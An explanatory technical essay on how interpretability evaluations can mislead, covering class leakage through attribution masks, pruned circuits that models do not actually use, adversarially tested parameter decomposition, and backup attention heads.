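The inequality alone doesn't quite prove a leak. Suppose the deleted pixel were filled so skilfully that no one could find it, with the animal still in view. The mask and the image would each indicate the class separately, so the mask would add little to the image. The mitigator would then be small and the inequality would hold, even though the new classifier gets its answer from the animal. Rong and colleagues acknowledge that a mask and an image that both depend on the class must share some information, so it is important that they also tested whether the altered image reveals the mask.

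They ran their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with eight attribution methods. To measure the information in the masks, they trained a classifier on the masks alone, without any pixel values. This classifier reached almost 80% accuracy for one of the methods, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages the scores over noisy copies of the image. Guessing would give 10%, and a classifier trained on the full photographs reached about 85%. They then trained a small network to tell filled pixels from original ones. The network almost never made a mistake when the fill was a fixed value.

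Their ROAR results for the same attribution method are consistent with this. The retrained classifier's accuracy was 74.9% with the top 10% of pixels deleted and 75.0% with the top 50% deleted. Redundant pixels could also produce this plateau, but the mask-only classifier shows that the pattern of deleted pixels was enough for accuracy at that level.

### Hiding the mask

Since the mask will often depend on the class, Rong and colleagues try to keep the altered image from revealing it. Their method, *noisy linear imputation*, fills each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

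$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

When neighbouring pixels are also missing, each has its own equation, and a computer solves the equations together. The last step adds a little random noise, because otherwise a network could learn to spot pixels that are exact averages of their surroundings. In their tests, this made filled pixels much harder, though not impossible, to detect.

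Switching from a fixed fill value to noisy linear imputation changed the rankings of the attribution methods. If masks leak the class, the leak should lower a method's score when important pixels are removed first and raise it when unimportant pixels are removed first, so the two versions of the test should disagree. With a fixed fill value and retraining, the two rankings of the eight methods had a correlation of −0.01. The variant of Integrated Gradients with the revealing masks came last in its family of four in one ranking and first in the other. With noisy linear imputation, it came first in both, and the correlation rose to 0.61.

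Retraining also made much less difference with the new fill. The rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 and 0.94 for the two deletion orders, up from 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and named the result ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes. Skipping retraining also removes the stage at which a classifier could learn to interpret the holes.

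The results were weaker on Food-101, a set of larger photographs of dishes. ROAD's two deletion orders had a correlation of −0.03, lower than the 0.32 with a fixed fill and no retraining. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' accuracy curves often lie close together on this dataset, so small differences can reorder them. They also argue that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method could be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at finding relevant ones. Both points are fair, but they make agreement between the two orders a limited test of whether the leak is gone.

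### When training rewards a code

Rong and colleagues' attribution methods were not designed to put the class into the mask. Some explanation methods train in a way that rewards exactly that. They consist of two networks: a *selector*, which takes in the whole input and picks a few features to keep, and a *predictor*, which has to produce the answer from the input with everything else blanked. Both networks train together to maximise

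$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid \text{masked } x) - \lambda \cdot (\text{number of features kept})\big]$$

where $q$ is the predictor's probability for the right answer and $\lambda$ is a charge for each feature. INVASE, one of the best-known methods of this type, uses such a charge. Another, L2X, fixes the number of features in advance.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that this objective favours encoding the class in the choice of features. The selector can do this because it receives the whole input and can predict the class from it. If there are at least as many features as classes, keeping a single feature is enough, because each class can be assigned its own. They proved that when the input fully determines the class, the optimal solution never keeps more than one feature.

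They demonstrated this on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The choice of one pixel out of 784 can convey up to 9.6 bits, and identifying a digit requires only 3.3. When they limited L2X to a single pixel per image, its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits. ROAR would not expose this, because a new classifier trained on the masked images would learn the same code.

To detect the code, Jethani and colleagues built an evaluator called EVAL-X. It trains on images in which a coin flip decides whether to keep each pixel, so the mask carries no information about the class and there is no code to learn. With L2X's chosen pixels, EVAL-X was right only 11.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. INVASE's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. Their own method, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random masks, and its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

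The 11.4% may be too low. Masks that keep each pixel with a probability of one half almost never keep just one out of 784, so EVAL-X was not trained on images that empty, and some of its errors may come from that gap rather than from a lack of information in the pixel. But it seems very unlikely that one pixel's brightness could identify 96% of digits under any evaluator. Two radiologists also ranked four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. They placed REAL-X well ahead of L2X, with average ranks of 1.08 and 3.57.

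In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) calculate how often such a system can mislabel an important feature. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. They call temperature a switch feature because it matters every day, but only through whether it is below 20°C.

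Suppose the selector blanks the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor learns that a blank means warm. The predictions are as good as before, and the selector avoids the penalty $\lambda$ on each warm day. The average loss is therefore $\lambda \cdot P(\text{warm})$ lower than with the intended solution, which always keeps the temperature. But the explanation now omits an important feature on every warm day.

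More generally, let the possible values of feature $X_i$ fall into cells $A_1,\dots,A_N$, and let the label depend on $X_i$ only through the cell. Then some selector and predictor achieve a lower loss than the intended pair while mislabelling $X_i$ as unimportant at a rate of

$$\max_k P(X_i \in A_k)$$

If 70% of days are warm, the rate is 70%. Ellinson and colleagues stress that this result shows only that such a solution exists. Training may never find it, for instance because it settles in a local minimum. Other codes might also hide the feature at an even higher rate.

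In the synthetic tests, one of the eleven features is a switch that is positive half the time, so the bound is 50%. INVASE identified the switch as important in about 51% of cases, almost exactly what the leaking solution would give. When Ellinson and colleagues corrected only the missed switches by hand, INVASE found at least 99.8% of the important features, so the leak explains nearly everything it had missed. L2X identified the switch in about 58% of cases, but this is weaker evidence because L2X missed about half of all the important features in these tests, and choosing five of the eleven features at random would include the switch 45% of the time.

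Their remedy is to replace a removed feature with a random draw from that feature's own distribution, so that no special value marks it as missing. With this change, the median rate of identifying the switch was 100%. They argue that a leak is impossible if the altered inputs have the same distribution as real ones. But they treat the set of kept features as fixed, whereas the selector chooses it after seeing the input.

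Two independent fair coin flips, with the second flip's original value as the label, are enough for a counterexample. The selector keeps the first coin if it matches the second, and otherwise replaces it with a fresh flip. It always replaces the second coin. The altered inputs are indistinguishable from pairs of fair coin flips, yet the first coin now matches the label 75% of the time, up from 50%. Ellinson and colleagues' experiments give no sign that training discovers codes like this one, but random replacement doesn't rule them out.

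### Explanations for an answer already known

In the coin example, the information leaks through the choice of which true values to show, even though no blank is visible. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, describe a leak of this kind in widely used attribution methods, including SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM. These methods produce a separate map for each class, so an experimenter has to choose which class to explain. If the experimenter chooses the true label, the map can rank evidence for that label above evidence against it. In one of their examples, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, and the discharge note says "denies chest pain". Without "denies", the chance appears to be 80%.

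They prove that a few features chosen this way can predict the label better than the whole input. Let $x_1$ be uniform between 0 and 1, let $x_2$ always be ½, and let the label be 1 with probability $(x_1+x_2)/2$. The explainer shows $x_1$ when it supports the true label and $x_2$ when it doesn't. If $x_1$ is 0.2, the correct probability of label 1 is 0.35. When the label is 1, the explainer shows only $x_2$, and the predictor gives label 1 a probability of 0.5. When the label is 0, the explainer shows $x_1$, and the predictor gives label 0 its correct probability of 0.65. The predicted probability of the true label is never lower than with both features, and is sometimes higher. Averaged over all inputs, the log loss is 0.65 with both features and 0.55 with one.

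The predictor in this proof uses only the values it receives and ignores which feature is missing, so training an evaluator on random masks doesn't prevent the leak.

An explainer without access to the label can't produce this effect, because of the *data processing inequality*. If $T$ comes from $X$ alone, possibly with some independent randomness, then it can't contain more information about $Y$ than $X$ does:

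$$I(T;Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

To see why, count the information that $X$ and $T$ jointly carry about $Y$ in both orders:

$$I(Y;X) + I(Y;T\mid X) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;X\mid T)$$

The second term on the left is zero because $T$ adds no information about $Y$ once $X$ is known. The last term can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

Here $X$ is the full input, $Y$ the label and $T$ the input after masking. The inequality implies $H(Y\mid X) \le H(Y\mid T)$, and no predictor using $T$ can have an average log loss below $H(Y\mid T)$. So if the explainer doesn't use the label, no predictor given the masked input can have a lower average log loss than an ideal predictor given the full input.

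They can still predict equally well, so they can still contain a code. The cat-and-dog explainer used only the predicted class, which is a function of the picture, and its single background pixel gave the same accuracy as the whole picture, 95%. With access to the true label, it would have reached 100%. The inequality also applies only to averages, so an explanation of the predicted class can still exaggerate in a particular case. Jethani and colleagues imagine a model that puts a patient's risk of death at 52%. A doctor starting a shift has no time to read all of the patient's notes and reads only the parts highlighted as important for that prediction. The highlighting may omit any evidence against it.

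They tested for the leak on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes, using an evaluator trained on random masks. When given the true label, many of the seven class-specific methods did better with a subset of features than with the full input. An imperfect evaluator could also cause this, for example if it handles small subsets better than complete inputs. But two of the other methods they tested never use the label, so any improvement those show over the full input must come from evaluator error. Their improvement was smaller, which suggests that most of the improvement for the class-specific methods came from leakage.

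The obvious precaution is to score explanations computed for the predicted class. When Jethani and colleagues did this, the ranking became less clear. Methods that take all classes into account did better on average on the heart and retinal data, but slightly worse on the discharge notes.

### A better score with less information

Song and colleagues use the data processing inequality to raise a separate objection to ROAR, one that doesn't depend on a leak through the mask. They blur the attribution map before ROAR turns it into a mask. The blurring uses neither the model nor the image, so for any given image the blurred map can't contain more information about the model than the original. If ROAR measured how much a map reveals about the model, blurring shouldn't systematically improve the score.

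Across three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three deletion rates, a Gaussian blur lowered the retrained classifier's accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons. A different filter, which spreads out the highest scores, lowered it in 74. The direction is consistent, though some of the differences are small and the comparisons overlap too much to count as 81 independent tests.

The likely reason is the shape of the mask. Song and colleagues compared two ways of deleting pixels from photographs of birds, neither of which used any information about the model. Accuracy was 71% after deleting half of the pixels at random, but 28% after deleting a random rectangle of the same area. Neighbouring pixels are very similar, so deleting scattered pixels removes little information, whereas deleting a block can remove a bird's whole head. Blurring a map clusters its high scores. Across unblurred maps, too,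 a measure of mask smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and deletion rate.

In their theoretical example, the input is two coin flips, and the label is the first. A map correctly marks the coin that a given model relies on, which is the first coin for half of the models. Deleting the marked coin therefore removes the label only half the time. If the map is then processed so that it always marks the first coin, it no longer reveals anything about the model, but deletion removes the label every time and the ROAR score is perfect.

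Some improvements from blurring may still be real. The inequality applies to the whole map, but ROAR uses only a mask made by thresholding it. Blurring could in principle bring out a region that matters to the model and that thresholding a noisy map would have broken up. Song and colleagues conclude only that a better ROAR score isn't, by itself, evidence that a map contains more information about the model.

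### What evaluators do about it, and what ROAD leaves open

Most of the remedies remove the connection between the mask and the class. Training an evaluator on random masks does this during training, and the same evaluator can test every attribution method. However, it has to predict well from any subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. The image benchmark from the first section prevents the leak by choosing what to cover independently of the picture. Experimenters who search for masks over a network's internal components face a similar choice.

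*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) offers a general definition of such codes, which had been lacking. It defines their extra predictive power through conditional dependence. Roughly, an explanation contains a code if the choice of features still helps predict the label once the values of those features are known. In the cat-and-dog example, the explainer's choice of the left background pixel is nearly enough to identify the label, even though the pixel's brightness is no help in predicting it.

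ROAD makes the mask harder to detect but doesn't remove the class information in it, so how much leaks depends on how well the fill hides the mask on a given dataset. Training a classifier on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, shows how much class information they contain, but this test isn't part of the ROAD procedure. ROAD also doesn't protect against leakage from explanations that use the true label, because the label can still leak through the pixels that remain visible.

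When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, blurring the maps with a Gaussian still improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons, two more than with ROAR. ROAD's fill may even contribute to this, because averaging the neighbours restores an isolated pixel well but can't restore the middle of a large hole. Song and colleagues recommend publishing the smoothness of the masks alongside the scores, so that readers can see whether a method ranks highly only because its masks are smooth.

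## Can a search over components find a circuit the model does not use?

The masks in the previous section differed for each input, so they could reveal the class of a particular picture. Circuit researchers usually apply the same mask to every prompt in a task. A fixed mask contains no information about any single prompt, but it can contain part of the solution to the task, because a search chose it from an enormous number of possible masks based on whether it gave the right answers.

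Researchers call this search circuit pruning. An optimiser adjusts a mask, which determines which components are ablated, until the few that remain reproduce a behaviour. If the combination of removals helped to produce the answer, part of the solution came from the mask, and the circuit may describe a computation that the intact model never performs.

### A search for the smallest working circuit

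In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) pruned language models that they had trained to be easy to interpret. In an ordinary, dense transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron takes input from many others. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, leaving about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models.

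They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for a circuit made of nodes. A node is a very small component: one neuron, one attention channel, or one place where a layer reads or writes a single number in the residual stream. The search works like this:

1. Give every node a score between −1 and 1.
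2. Keep the nodes with positive scores, and freeze the others at their mean activation over the training data.
3. Run the task and compute the loss, plus a charge for each node kept.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent. The jump from "remove" to "keep" has no useful gradient, so a smooth curve stands in for it in this calculation.
5. At the end, find the number of nodes that just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15, which means a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. Then rescale and shift the final logits to improve the fit.

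At any given task loss, the sparse models had circuits about a sixteenth the size of those in dense models of similar overall ability. The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. When Gao and colleagues ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model, performance fell severely.

The search minimises the task loss and the number of nodes. This objective doesn't compare the circuit with the intact model, so any set of removals that leaves few nodes and still yields the right answers satisfies it.

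### How removals can do the work

Suppose the logit difference on some prompt is a sum of contributions from four components:

$$2 + 1 + 4 - 4 = 3$$

Ablating the last two together leaves 3. A search that penalizes every component it keeps will drop both, so they will look idle. But ablating only the 4 leaves −1, which reverses the model's answer.

The reverse test doesn't reveal the mistake. Ablating the 2 and the 1 leaves $4 - 4 = 0$, so the proposed circuit looks necessary as well as sufficient.

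Contributions that cancel on one prompt can still matter on another. The model computes them even when they don't change the output, and on a different prompt they might not cancel (4 and −3, for example). An explanation that leaves them out will then be wrong, and a reader couldn't tell this from the explanation.

The same freedom lets a search produce results that the model doesn't. By choosing which of the four contributions to keep, the search can produce every whole number from −4 to 7. Four components allow 16 masks, and each added component doubles that number.

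Gao and colleagues concede that mean ablation is an imperfect test, but they argue that it is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because pushing a network into unfamiliar states should harm performance much more often than it helps. That is plausible when the ablation is chosen without regard to its result, but pruning chooses the ablation by its result, so it will find the rare combinations that help. Gao and colleagues also report that a stricter test, taken from a method called causal scrubbing, was much harder to pass in early experiments. That test replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values that the node takes on other inputs.

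### Four tests of pruned circuits

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small, sparse two-layer transformers on simple stories and pruned them to find circuits for three language tasks. The main result mostly held up, since the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one at the same loss on two of the tasks, though the advantage was smaller and less consistent on the third. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then checked in four ways whether they matched the models.

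Drori tested pruning on a nonsensical task. In the ordinary version, the model sees a prompt such as "when leo ran to the beach," and should continue with "he", or with "she" if the name is female. Drori changed the targets to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. No model would have learned this rule from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with a loss below 0.05, or more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

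This is less surprising given how much information a choice of nodes can carry. Choosing 30 nodes out of 10,000 can specify about 290 bits. The task used ten names, and a rule that assigns one of two words to each name takes at most 10 bits. The model had already learned to distinguish male from female names, and the mask could supply the rest of the rule. Drori also cites earlier work in which masking networks with random weights, which contain no learned circuit, produced good performance on image tasks.

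A commenter on the post objected that anyone who searches through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will find a usable screw, but that the shape of a real screw is still informative. The objection is partly right, because a circuit for a nonsense task doesn't prove that circuits for real tasks are false, and the nonsense circuit was three times as large. But the fact that a search found one means that a small circuit with a low loss is weak evidence that the model uses that circuit.

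The remaining checks concern tasks the models can do. In the intact model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token of a pronoun prompt to the name. The pruned circuit relies on that head but leaves out this step, because it keeps none of the nodes that determine where the head attends. The head therefore attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the nodes it keeps respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an average over all tokens is enough to pick up the name.

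Pruning can also change a node's function. Drori found one node whose activation is negative on female names in the pruned circuit but positive on male names in the intact model. Another node separates questions from statements in the pruned circuit, but in the intact model its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict which kind of sentence it is. A node computes from the output of earlier layers, so freezing most of those layers can give it a new role. A researcher who labelled these nodes from the pruned circuit would be describing roles that pruning had created.

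The last check tested whether circuits behave like the model on slightly different prompts. In a simplified version of the indirect-object task, the prompt "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" should continue with "him", because the pronoun refers to Leo. Drori pruned only on prompts with one male and one female name, where the correct pronoun can be found either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. These two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The intact model completed 81% of those same-gender prompts correctly, compared with 89% of the mixed ones.

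Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts and kept the 77 circuits that reached a loss below 0.15. Many gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, as a circuit would if it used only the second name. Others got these prompts right. All 77 came from the same model, so they can't all accurately describe how it handles the task.

### How far the tests reach

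Gao and colleagues froze removed nodes at their mean, but Drori froze them at zero because that gave smaller circuits. A commenter, apparently from the original team, called the evidence of changed nodes and attention patterns "very crisp" but was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, since their own experiments had generally found the opposite. Drori wrote that mean ablation might have been more faithful in hindsight, though it took about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. The tests therefore show that this kind of search can return a false circuit, but not how often the circuits that Gao and colleagues published are false.

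There is good evidence that the model uses at least one of those circuits. The circuit for nested lists in Python estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If the model does this, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to treat a nested list as if it were not nested. Gao and colleagues tried this on the unpruned model, and it made the predicted mistake. Unmatched brackets in a comment before the list also caused an error, in the opposite direction. A circuit that existed only because of the mask would probably not have predicted either failure.

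Drori's criticism also applies only to the pruning and has little bearing on whether sparse weights make a model easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights, including some from Drori's models, rather than pruned circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

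### A smaller stream makes small signals louder

Layer normalisation is another reason a pruned circuit can succeed with very few nodes. Removing most of the network shrinks the residual stream, so normalisation amplifies whatever is left, as in the first section's example.

Suppose many nodes together push 20 units towards the right answer in a stream of size 100. Normalisation divides this push by the stream's size, giving $20/100 = 0.2$. If a circuit keeps 2 of those units and the pruned stream has size 5, normalisation gives $2/5 = 0.4$, so the push is twice as strong after normalisation even though the circuit kept only a tenth of it.

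To prevent this amplification, the experimenter can freeze the normalisation by reusing the intact run's divisors in the pruned run. The circuit in this example would then pass on only $2/100 = 0.02$. When Drori froze the normalisation, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss, as expected if they had depended on the amplification.

But freezing didn't make the circuits reliably faithful. On same-gender prompts, it improved the circuits from a larger model and worsened those from a smaller one. Drori found this surprising and suggested it may be partly due to chance, because each model's 100 runs all used a single set of pruning settings, which may have been lucky or unlucky. Freezing also doesn't address contributions that cancel.

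### Does the problem extend to neuron circuits?

Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, commented on Drori's post that the same thing had happened in his team's own circuits. He argued that in a very large network, an experimenter who ablates many nodes completely can get almost any result with very few nodes left, because the search only has to remove sets of important nodes whose effects cancel in the right way. Bushnaq suspected that recent work on neurons might also have this problem, but said he hadn't verified it.

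He named no paper, but he was probably thinking of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Many researchers had assumed that circuits made of individual neurons would be too large to be useful. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, chooses between singular and plural verbs, and found that about 200 MLP neurons were nearly enough. They score a circuit $C$ by

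$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average logit difference, $M$ is the intact model, and $\varnothing$ means that every node is at its mean. A second score, completeness, applies the same formula to the model with the circuit ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

If the ablated model scores 0, the circuit made of 2 and 1 in the earlier sum gets exactly those scores, so they can't confirm or rule out Bushnaq's suspicion. But the way Arora and colleagues chose their neurons makes the problem less likely. They estimated each neuron's effect from gradients, ranked the neurons, and kept the top ones. They could adjust only how many to keep, so they couldn't search for convenient combinations. Neurons that cancel each other could still go unnoticed among the low-ranked ones, because the test ablates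 those all at once.

Gao and colleagues found that a learned mask gives much smaller circuits than a ranking by gradients, and they present this as an advantage of learned masks. After Drori's tests, it is unclear whether this is an advantage, since a learned mask may find smaller circuits by searching better or by exploiting cancellation.

Drori expected attribution graphs to be more faithful for a similar reason, and asked someone to check. These graphs trace a single answer back through a network by estimating how strongly its parts influence one another. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the substitute network that many such graphs use to imitate the original's MLPs. In a toy model with a known algorithm, the substitute could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same output. This error comes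 from training the substitute, so avoiding learned masks wouldn't prevent it.

### Leaving the removed parts free to return

Bushnaq's remedy is to stop removing all the unwanted parts at once. If they are irrelevant, it shouldn't matter which ones we remove, or how completely. In the sum above, removing only the 4 is enough to show that it was relevant.

The idea comes from parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights, rather than its activations, into components. Ablating a component then means subtracting it from the weights, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a replacement activation. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, 2025) require that the components $P_1, \dots, P_C$ add up to the model's weights $\theta$ and that only a few of them be needed on any one input.

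They show with a counterexample that this is not enough. Train a set of small expert networks from scratch, one for each task the model can do, and call them $P_1, \dots, P_{C-1}$. Then define the last component as whatever is missing:

$$P_C = \theta - \sum_{c=1}^{C-1} P_c$$

The components now add up to the model exactly, and for each task a single expert gives the right answer with everything else removed. But the experts have nothing to do with how the model works. The last component cancels them, as the −4 cancelled the 4. Braun and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the output stay the same when any combination of the unneeded components is removed, fully or partially.

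Nobody can test every combination. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, test random ones instead. They divide each weight matrix into *subcomponents*, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. A separate network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance $g$, a number between 0 and 1, for the current input. The mask that multiplies the subcomponent is

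$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $g=1$, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays fully on. If $g=0$, the mask equals $r$, so the subcomponent may be off, on or anywhere between. With $g=0.5$, it varies between half and fully on. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance predictions so that the masked model matches the original for whatever values of $r$ come up, while a penalty pushes every $g$ towards zero.

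In the sum, a mask that gives the 2 and the 1 an importance of 1, and the other two an importance of 0, produces

$$2 + 1 + 4r_1 - 4r_2$$

The average is still 3, but the result ranges from −1 to 7, with a mean squared error of about 2.7. Training can remove that error only by raising the importance of the two cancelling components.

This limits the information the mask can carry. An ordinary mask can force some parts on and others off. With the formula above, $g$ can still force a part on but not off, because $r$ determines how far each unneeded part is removed. A circuit that works only when certain parts are absent will therefore fail. When every $r$ is 1, the masked model is the full sum of its subcomponents, so the same choice of important parts has to work for both the whole model and the heavily ablated one.

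This protection matters because the network that predicts $g$ can be powerful. In the later version for language models, it has around 500 million parameters, judging by its published dimensions, which is several times as many as the model it helps to explain. Like the selectors in the previous section, it can infer a lot about the answer before choosing what to keep. With ordinary masks, a decomposition could store a separate component for every training input and switch on only the one that gives the right output. With random masks, the components stored for other inputs would also be partly on and would interfere.

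### From random masks to an adversary

Stochastic decomposition recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models that Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tried, but random masks were too lenient in language models. Suppose 1,000 subcomponents each contribute +0.01 to some logit on every prompt, another 1,000 each contribute −0.01, and the mask treats them all as unimportant. Random values of $r$ mostly preserve the balance, so the total typically moves by only about 0.13. Setting $r$ to 1 for all the positive ones and 0 for all the negative ones moves it by 10, but a random draw will almost never produce that combination.

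Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary, a second optimiser that adjusts $r$ by gradient ascent to make the masked model's output as different as possible from the original's. Training then adjusts the decomposition to withstand it. The adversary can't change anything with an importance of 1, so it succeeds only if the mask has left out something that matters. According to Bushnaq, this also makes it unnecessary to freeze layer normalisation. This is probably because the adversary can leave the rest of the network on, so a circuit can't depend on a shrunken residual stream.

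They decomposed a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on general text. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, of which an average of 205 had an importance above zero at any one token. The loss on new text was 2.71 for the intact model, 2.84 with random masks, and 2.94 with every subcomponent of zero importance removed. These gaps are substantial, because the model had reached a loss of 2.84 after only about 27% of its original training computation, and 2.94 after about 12%.

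The adversary did much more damage, and the amount depended on how long it searched. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's predictions:

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

For comparison, guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the adversary had found supposedly unimportant parts whose removal made the model far worse than guessing. The decomposition fails by the strict definition. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is less robust than they would like.

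### Six subcomponents or a hundred and fifty

They also used the decomposition to compare ways of pruning for a single prediction. Given "The princess lost", the intact model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". They searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction, once with ordinary masks and once with random and adversarial ones. The last three columns give the probability of "her" when they tested each circuit:

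| Masks during the search | Size of circuit | Ordinary mask | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The circuit of six is small and interpretable, so it would look like a success in most studies. One path carries the information that the princess is female, and another responds to the verb "lost" and favours a pronoun. But the circuit's probability for "her" is well above the intact model's, which should raise suspicion. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six subcomponents are enough to promote "her" but don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. An ordinary mask removes those parts, so it doesn't test whether the circuit works when they are active. A search with random masks alone found 14 subcomponents, which also gave "her" a probability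 below 0.0005 under adversarial masks.

The small circuit's two paths correspond almost exactly to the strongest paths in the large one, so ordinary pruning found real parts of the mechanism but made it look as if there was little else. This is a milder failure than some that Drori reports, where nodes took on functions they didn't have in the intact model. Even the large circuit is incomplete, since adversarial masks still lower its probability to 0.443.

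A circuit trained against an adversary will do better against that adversary, so the table alone doesn't prove that the larger circuit is closer to the truth. A second example gives more independent evidence. Given "< u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the relevant attention outputs in the second layer (numbered layer 1) of the intact model, the probability fell to 0.015, so those outputs matter. They then removed the same outputs from a circuit of 158 subcomponents. The probability stayed at about 1 with an ordinary mask on the rest of the model, but fell to 0.021 with adversarial masks, close to the 0.015 measured in the intact model.

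Bushnaq and colleagues believe the problem affects any method that searches for small circuits without an adversary, which includes much of the published work. Their evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model, so it is still unclear how widely the problem applies.

### When the adversary is too strong

An adversary with no restrictions would also reject good circuits. Many researchers think networks store more mechanisms than they have neurons by letting the mechanisms overlap. On any given prompt, the unused mechanisms still add a little random interference. This interference mostly cancels, so the network still works, and an explanation can reasonably leave it out. But an adversary could keep the interference that pushes in one direction and remove the rest, so that it no longer cancels.

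Suppose again that there are 2,000 unused subcomponents, each contributing +0.01 or −0.01, but that the signs now vary at random from prompt to prompt. On a single prompt, an adversary can still shift the output by about 10 by keeping the thousand or so positive ones. If the logit difference is 3, that shift would be enough to overturn a good explanation.

Unlike real cancellation, interference has signs that change from prompt to prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same values of $r$ for all the prompts in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition. If the signs are fixed, as in the earlier example, the shift is still 10 on every prompt. If they are random, one set of values can produce an average shift of at most about 0.7 in a chosen direction over 128 prompts. In training, for a similar purpose, they carry the adversary's values over from one batch to the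 next and adjust them for only three steps each time, so the values can't fit the current prompts closely.

Sharing values across a batch offers little protection when a circuit concerns only one prompt, as in the princess example. The main limit on the adversary there was that it had only four steps. Some of the drop from 0.895 to below 0.0005 could therefore come from the adversary exploiting interference, although the larger circuit withstood an equally short attack much better.

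The test can also be too strict about how it divides the model. Two subcomponents that always cancel could be treated as one larger component that does nothing, which an explanation could leave out. If an adversary can switch them separately, the explanation has to include both. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents only after training, so their adversary doesn't account for these groups.

They have no fully satisfying rule for how much robustness to require. They suggest considering which ablations researchers would realistically perform, for example to erase a model's knowledge of biology, and requiring the explanation to hold under those ablations on nearly all the inputs that matter.

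## Can the signal travel by a route the ablation does not touch?

Even if an experimenter picks one component in advance and overwrites it with a value unrelated to the prompt, the answer may still reach the output by another route, making a component that matters appear unimportant. An intervention can also make an unimportant component appear to matter, by changing the output through a path that the intact model doesn't use.

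### Backup heads

In GPT-2 small, three attention heads do most of the final step of the indirect-object task by attending to the right name and copying it to the end of the prompt. Wang and colleagues, who named these heads name movers, found that knocking out all three at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

They then looked for heads that wrote the name to the output in the damaged model, and called the eight strongest ones "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these heads behave much like name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two mostly copy the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

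A circuit without its backups can still reproduce the model's behaviour, so Wang and colleagues added a test for missing duplicates. They remove the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$, and compare the average logit differences $F$:

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

If the model has a duplicate of $K$ that the circuit lacks, removing $K$ from both ruins the circuit but not the model, and the gap between them is large. The circuit, including its backups, did well on this test when $K$ was a random set or a single class of heads. But a greedy search for sets with a large gap found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's full logit difference.

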